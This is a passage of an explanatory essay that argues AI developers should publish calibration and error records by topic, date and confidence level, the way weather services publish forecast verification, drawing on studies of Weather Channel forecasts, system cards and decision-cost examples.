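They conclude that AI models need at least as thorough an evaluation as physics-based ones, and arguably a more thorough one, because scientists understand AI models less well. They don't call for replacing existing verification methods, and they warn against letting the needs of AI systems shape the methods used to judge them. A developer can choose the measures, variables and periods that favour its own model, and even an objective score may reward something users don't want, such as overly smooth forecasts. They also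 recommend more varied reference data, and the dispute over record-breaking heat supports that recommendation. They leave open whether it is circular to judge a model by the score its developers trained it to optimise.

Their most general warning is that evaluations of AI weather models have covered "one or a few years at best", which is short compared with the slower variations of the atmosphere. They add that the same caution applies to physics-based forecasts. The number of forecasts can hide the problem, since two years of global forecasts contain millions of values but only two winters in each hemisphere. If a type of winter has an independent one-in-ten chance of occurring each year, a two-year test has an 81% chance of missing it.

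AI developers can make the same mistake with far more data. Ten thousand test questions written in one month share that month's laws, news and software versions, so they are a single sample of the conditions that change over time. Developers have one advantage over meteorologists, which is that parliaments and software companies usually announce their changes. A developer can therefore often find out when part of an old record stopped applying, even without knowing how wrong the system's confidence has become.

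## What developers should test and publish

A developer who learns that a tax law has changed knows which part of a system's record to doubt. Users can do the same only if the developer has published that record by topic and date. Weather services routinely publish such records.

### What weather services publish

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, sets common rules for checking forecasts so that people can compare results between centres. The Japan Meteorological Agency collects the results for ensembles. Under its *Guideline on the exchange and use of EPS verification results* (2024), forecasting centres report every month on the ensemble's average error, its spread, its CRPS and the calibration of its probabilities, separately for the northern hemisphere, the southern hemisphere and the tropics, and for each forecast time. Some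 centres' results are still unavailable, according to the agency's website, *Lead Centre on Verification of Ensemble Prediction System*.

For calibration, the centres submit counts, not just a score. A sample in the guideline covers one-day forecasts of unusually high air pressure in the northern hemisphere in October 2003, from an ensemble with 25 members. These are four of its 26 rows, with the percentages worked out from the counts:

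| Members forecasting high pressure | Forecast probability | Occurred | Did not occur | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 55,781 | 0.04% |
| 13 | 52% | 54 | 125 | 30% |
| 20 | 80% | 111 | 58 | 65% |
| 25 | 100% | 1,706 | 58 | 97% |

Grid points near the poles have less weight in the counts because they represent smaller areas. Anyone can use the full table to draw a reliability diagram, calculate the Brier score and see that this ensemble overestimated the probability of high pressure.

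Under the guideline, centres should verify the complete ensemble as they advise people to use it, but without any later statistical correction. An AI developer should likewise test a system with the tools, instructions and settings that users get. But if users see corrected confidence estimates, the developer has to test those. Publishing the uncorrected results as well would show how much the system depends on the correction.

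A WMO standard for forecasts months ahead, reproduced by the Met Office, includes reliability diagrams with a measure of sharpness among its core requirements. Visitors to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Verification of Probabilistic Forecasts (Diagrams)* can choose a diagram by variable, region, event, starting month and number of months ahead. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* includes diagrams that also give the reliability and resolution parts of the Brier score.

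Archives let outsiders ask questions the forecasters didn't ask. In *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) used ECMWF's ensemble forecasts for 2021, from a public dataset, to calculate what the forecasts would have cost farmers and wind-power companies. Where there is no archive, outsiders have to build one. For *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997) collected about a year of forecasts for Oklahoma City from the National Weather Service and the local media, and published the raw data. They found that no forecaster was clearly the best.

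### What outsiders found about The Weather Channel

The Weather Channel, a private American broadcaster, kept no archive of its website forecasts, so Bickel and Kim recorded them every day from November 2004 to January 2006 for *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008). They compared 169,163 rain probabilities for 42 American cities with hourly readings from nearby weather stations.

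The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts were well calibrated from 40% to 90%, but its low probabilities were far too high. It gave a 20% chance of rain 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5% of the time. The scoring may explain part of this gap. The forecasts covered the day from 7 a.m., but in eastern cities Bickel and Kim counted rain only from 11 a.m., when The Weather Channel prepared the forecast. Next-day forecasts don't have this problem, but they were also miscalibrated at 20% and below.

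The Weather Channel used the highest hourly probability of rain as its forecast for the whole 12-hour day. The chance of rain at some point in the day is at least that high, so this definition should have made the forecasts too low, which makes the excess more surprising.

Bickel and Kim traced the likely cause to the software that forecasters used to edit forecasts. Forecasters changed the probability indirectly, by editing a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". The software then made the smallest adjustment to the weather values that would fit the new words. It counted any probability up to 29% as dry, so it apparently made little distinction between low probabilities. An AI developer can introduce a similar fault by converting a model's percentages into phrases or colours, so the final display needs its own test.

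Forecasters rarely edited anything more than six days ahead, and those forecasts were worse. Eight days ahead, the computer gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times but a 50% chance only 95 times. The skill scores also differed by season:

| Days ahead | Skill, October–March | Skill, April–September |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 23% |
| 1 | 39% | 19% |
| 3 | 19% | 11% |
| 6 | 6% | 4% |
| 8 | −5% | −23% |

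Even these scores may overstate The Weather Channel's skill. The reference forecast used one base rate for all 42 cities, so The Weather Channel got some credit for knowing that Seattle is wetter than Phoenix. Hamill and Juras demonstrated this effect with their two islands.

In a larger follow-up, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) collected almost 13 million forecasts from the National Weather Service and two private companies. Their results for The Weather Channel in seven central states are a good argument for reporting by lead time. Rain followed 71% of its 60% forecasts made six days ahead, but only 34% of those made nine days ahead. When all lead times were pooled, rain followed 60% forecasts less often (44% of the time) than 50% forecasts (56%), because so many of the 60% forecasts were for distant days. Bickel and colleagues left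 out any combination of probability and lead time with fewer than 30 forecasts.

### What AI developers disclose

When AI companies release a model, they publish a system card that describes its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model responds safely to difficult conversations. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

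Tests like these are good for finding faults, but they can exaggerate progress. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 5% of conversations, independently. If a developer collects 100 conversations on which the old model failed, the new one will fail on only about five and will look far safer. OpenAI acknowledges this for its tests of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training). It says it expects older models to score lower because the attacks were designed to defeat earlier models. A random sample of conversations would give a fair comparison.

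The card also says that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because the tests and graders change. Weather services face the same problem, and common definitions help them limit it. OpenAI records corrections better than the weather exchange does, where a centre that revises its monthly table overwrites the old file. According to its change log, OpenAI revised some health results on 22 September 2026 after finding an error in the test setup.

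A test result also depends on how the developer runs the model. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it tests safety at the lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for most use, and capabilities at the highest. Both choices are reasonable, but a calibration result for one setting may not apply to the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms with different safeguards, so a report should name both the reasoning setting and the form tested.

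Some tests let a model decline to answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for hard factual questions in 12 languages. The model answered 12.1% incorrectly and said it was unsure about 55.2%. If it got the rest right, it was right on about 73% of the questions it answered. These figures aren't enough to support the summary's description of the model as well calibrated, because they don't include how confident it was in its answers. The percentages would be the same if it had given those answers 73% confidence, which would be calibrated, or 95%, which would be badly overconfident.

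These documents mostly describe a model at release. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reports that OpenAI launched a website for safety results in May 2025 and promised to update it periodically. Repeating a test can reveal changes in the model, but not in what users ask.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. Under Article 13, they must also report how the system performs for specific groups of people, where appropriate. Neither article mentions calibration. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI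 in regulated products such as medical devices.

### A reporting standard

A developer could adapt the weather services' practice by publishing a short report for each type of task. The developer should define the event, state who decides whether it happened, and explain where the confidence comes from, since a model's written percentages and token probabilities can differ. The report should also include the base rate, which for AI confidence is the system's accuracy on that type of task, so that readers have a reference for judging skill.

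Developers should report the number of cases at each confidence level, the Brier score with its reliability, resolution and uncertainty components, and separate results for groups of cases chosen in advance. For severe failures, they should report the number of trials and the highest failure rate consistent with the results. They should label each result with the model version and date, then repeat the full evaluation after release on a random sample of real use.

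Here is such a report for an imaginary assistant that answers questions about employment law. **Every figure in this table is invented.**

| Item | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Version 3.1, May 2026 | Version 3.1, June–August 2026 |
| Cases | 2,000 questions written by lawyers | 500 answers drawn at random from use |
| Event | Two lawyers agree that the answer is right under the law on that date | Same |
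| Source of confidence | Percentage written by the model at its default setting | Same |
| Base rate (all answers) | 77% right | 72% right |
| 95% confidence | 940 of 1,000 right (94%) | 225 of 250 right (90%) |
| 75% confidence | 420 of 600 right (70%) | 96 of 150 right (64%) |
| 50% confidence | 180 of 400 right (45%) | 39 of 100 right (39%) |
| Brier score | 0.142 | 0.169 |
| Reliability − resolution + uncertainty | 0.001 − 0.036 + 0.177 | 0.007 − 0.040 + 0.202 |
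| Brier skill score | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Law unchanged for a year | 1,422 of 1,800 right (79%) | 312 of 400 right (78%) |
| Law amended within a year | 118 of 200 right (59%) | 48 of 100 right (48%) |
| Answers citing a law that doesn't exist | 0 of 2,000 (rate below 0.15%) | 0 of 500 (rate below 0.6%) |

Average confidence is 80% in both periods, and we assume it is also 80% in both strata. The assistant was overconfident by 3 percentage points before release and by 8 points afterwards. Its resolution didn't get worse, so its confidence still separates better answers from worse ones, and lowering the percentages would remove much of the damage.

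Overall accuracy fell from 77% to 72%, partly because questions about recently amended laws made up a tenth of the test but a fifth of real use. With accuracy in each stratum unchanged, that change of mix would have reduced overall accuracy to 75%. The other three points come from lower accuracy within the strata, mainly on amended laws. The drop there from 59% to 48% is less than twice its standard error, so the developer should grade more of those answers before concluding that they have got worse. The figures from before release already justify a warning, because 80% confidence was 21 points too high for amended laws.

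The developer must draw the sample at random from real use, not from users' complaints, and grade the system's original output, even where a human reviewer corrected it.

The developer also has to start a new record when the model changes. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists several model updates for October 2026, and a three-month sample that mixed versions might not describe any of them accurately. To get results for a new version sooner, the developer can run it on recent graded questions that it hasn't trained on, much as weather services use reforecasts to test a new model on past weather.

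### When the probabilities lead to the expected losses

A reliability diagram treats an error in a 20% forecast much like an equal error in a 95% forecast, but the two may have very different consequences for a user. Decision calibration compares the losses that a user should expect from acting on the forecasts with the losses that follow. For each case, the user picks the action with the lowest expected cost according to the forecast. Then

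cost gap = | average expected cost − average observed cost |.

If the gap is zero, the user can budget from the forecasts. But a zero gap, like good calibration, doesn't make forecasts informative, so the user should also look at the observed cost.

Suppose two AI systems each give 500 answers with 97% confidence and 500 with 60% confidence. These are the shares that are right:

| | At 97% confidence | At 60% confidence | Overall accuracy | ECE |
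|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 97% | 50% | 73.5% | 0.05 |
| System B | 90% | 57% | 73.5% | 0.05 |

Suppose a law firm can check an answer for €5 and the check always catches an error. If the firm relies on a wrong answer, it loses €100, so it should check every answer with less than 95% confidence. It expects to spend €2,500 checking the 60% answers and lose €1,500 to errors among the rest, a total of €4,000. With system A, the total is exactly €4,000. With system B, 50 of the unchecked answers are wrong, which brings the total to €7,500.

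A marketing agency also pays €5 for a check but loses only €10 from an error, so it relies on any answer with at least 50% confidence. It relies on all 1,000 answers and expects to lose €2,150. Each system makes 265 errors, so the agency loses €2,650 with either one.

Accuracy and ECE can't separate the two systems. The Brier score favours system A (0.145 against 0.170), but it doesn't show that system B would nearly double the law firm's costs or that the choice makes no difference to the agency. The law firm needs a large test of high-confidence answers. With 500 answers, the standard error on a 97% success rate is about 0.8 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish that rate from the firm's 95% threshold. With 100 answers, it is 1.7 points, which is too large. If the developer publishes the counts at each level of confidence, users can calculate their own costs, so the developer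 doesn't have to guess what errors cost each user.

Raeth and Ludwig applied decision calibration to two weather ensembles, ECMWF's physics-based one and the AI model ArchesWeatherGen. They invented cost functions for three European decisions: protecting crops from frost, protecting people from heat, and committing to an amount of wind power in advance. By the usual measures, the two ensembles forecast temperature about equally well. But in the frost task, the AI model had smaller cost gaps for plants that die only at low temperatures, and this advantage shrank or reversed for more sensitive plants. In the heat task, it did better at higher danger thresholds. For wind power a day ahead, it had a slightly worse CRPS but led to slightly lower costs.

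Rankings plausibly depend on the task, but Raeth and Ludwig's rankings are weak evidence because they checked each ensemble against a different dataset, ERA5 for the AI model and ECMWF's own analysis for the physics-based one. This kind of choice was enough to reverse the ranking for record heat.

They also calculated the gap for each forecast before averaging, so that opposite errors couldn't cancel out. This penalises forecasts that correctly express uncertainty. Suppose the true chance of frost is 30%, protection costs 4 and an unprotected crop loses 10. The farmer leaves the crop unprotected and expects to lose 3, but actually loses either 0 or 10. The average gap for individual nights is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2. A forecast of 0% would lead to the same decision but an average gap of only 3. If the evaluator averages the expected and actual costs before calculating the gap, the correct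 forecast has a gap of 0 and the 0% forecast has a gap of 3. Averaging this way within strata would also reduce the cancelling, without rewarding false certainty.

Users who face the same event may act at different probabilities, depending on their circumstances. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* measured false alarms for the start of the Indian monsoon because a farmer who plants too early may lose the crop. Farmers without savings might want to plant only when the probability of onset is very high, so a developer serving them should check the highest probabilities most carefully. The study found that the models it tested were generally overconfident.

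### Which figures help people decide

Published figures are useful only if people make better decisions with them. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested several ways of describing an AI system's accuracy to 272 American adults. Participants saw details such as age, education and working hours for 40 people and judged whether each earned more than $80,000 a year. Those with AI help also saw predictions from a system that was right 80% of the time. Everyone learned the correct answer after each decision and could earn a bonus for good results.

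One group saw only the AI's prediction, and another also learned that the AI was right 80% of the time overall. A third saw the AI's confidence in each prediction. A fourth saw both its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people. The researchers had trained a second program to predict the AI's mistakes, and they counted people as similar if that program put them in the same group.

The odds in this table compare each group with the group that saw only the prediction, after adjusting for age and performance in practice rounds. An error is "confident" if the displayed confidence or similar-case accuracy was misleadingly high.

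| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Odds of following a confident error | Odds of following an unconfident error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction and similar-case accuracy | 81.5% | 1.9 | 0.6 |

People who saw the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases did significantly better than people who had no AI, but those who saw only its overall accuracy didn't. This is weak support for publishing results by type of case. The similar-case and overall-accuracy groups differed by only 1.9 points, about one standard error, so the experiment doesn't establish that either is better. Plain confidence scores worked at least as well as similar-case accuracy.

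In a later article about the same experiment, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), members of the team write that information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong. The original results don't support this. People given that information were more likely to follow the AI's confident errors than people who saw only its prediction. They were somewhat less likely to do so than people who saw confidence scores, but that difference wasn't significant.

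The benefit came mainly from participants following the AI more often when it was right. The researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a useful warning and half with false reassurance, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. After a change in conditions, such as a new tax rule, most errors might come with false reassurance. Displaying confidence could then make decisions worse, so developers should keep checking the displayed confidence after release.

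An AI's high confidence can also make people less careful. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave too little weight to AI predictions in general but put in less effort when the AI was confident. A developer can't measure either effect without testing the system with its users.

### Cost, confidentiality and gaming

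Developers may find this grading too expensive. Bickel and Kim could score 169,163 forecasts cheaply because public weather stations had already recorded the outcomes. For the imaginary legal assistant, grading 500 answers would take about 167 hours if two lawyers each spent ten minutes on every answer. This is a real obstacle for a small company, but publishing results from fewer answers is better than publishing nothing. With 100 graded answers and 75% accuracy, the 95% interval extends about 8 points either way. That is wide, but it would still show that a system claiming 95% accuracy was overconfident.

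If errors at high confidence do the most harm, developers can also grade more high-confidence answers, as long as they correct for the extra sampling in the overall results. Tasks with automatic outcomes, such as code with tests, take much less work to check. The extent of testing should also depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do, so a system that suggests film titles doesn't need two expert graders.

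Confidentiality justifies withholding users' conversations, but not the results. The weather exchange shows that counts at each probability level are enough to draw a reliability diagram. A developer can leave out very small groups to protect privacy and avoid unreliable percentages. Scoring also doesn't require the developer to reveal how the model works. Bickel and Kim found the faults in the forecasts of The Weather Channel, a private company, using only what it had made public, although one of its meteorologists helped to explain them.

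Outsiders can't confirm from counts alone that a developer graded the answers honestly. An independent auditor could regrade a random sample under a confidentiality agreement if the developer stored each answer, its confidence and the model version before grading. Outsiders can also ask a public model their own questions and score the answers, but those questions may not resemble what ordinary users ask.

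The objection about gaming is the most serious, because a published test gives developers a target. Weather researchers have already seen this with AI models whose developers use verification scores in training. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025), an account of a workshop of more than 200 experts, reports that training on some scores makes forecasts too smooth, while training on others makes them predict too much rain. The response is to compare AI and physics-based models in a common test that uses many measures, includes regional results and extreme events, and aims to keep test data out of training.

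AI developers can use similar protections. Publishing accuracy alongside a proper score leaves little to gain from misreporting confidence or from giving wrong answers with low confidence. An outside body can write new questions for each round and keep them secret until the test is over. OpenAI already does something similar for jailbreaks, taking half of the attacks in each of its fixed tests for GPT-6 Astra from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data.

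Even when the test questions are secret, a developer can choose the most flattering strata or dates after seeing the results. To prevent this, the developer can announce the measures, strata, sample size and publication date before the test, then publish the results whatever they are. Results from real use are harder to train for than a fixed test, but a developer can still distort them by choosing which answers to grade. Someone else should therefore draw the sample.
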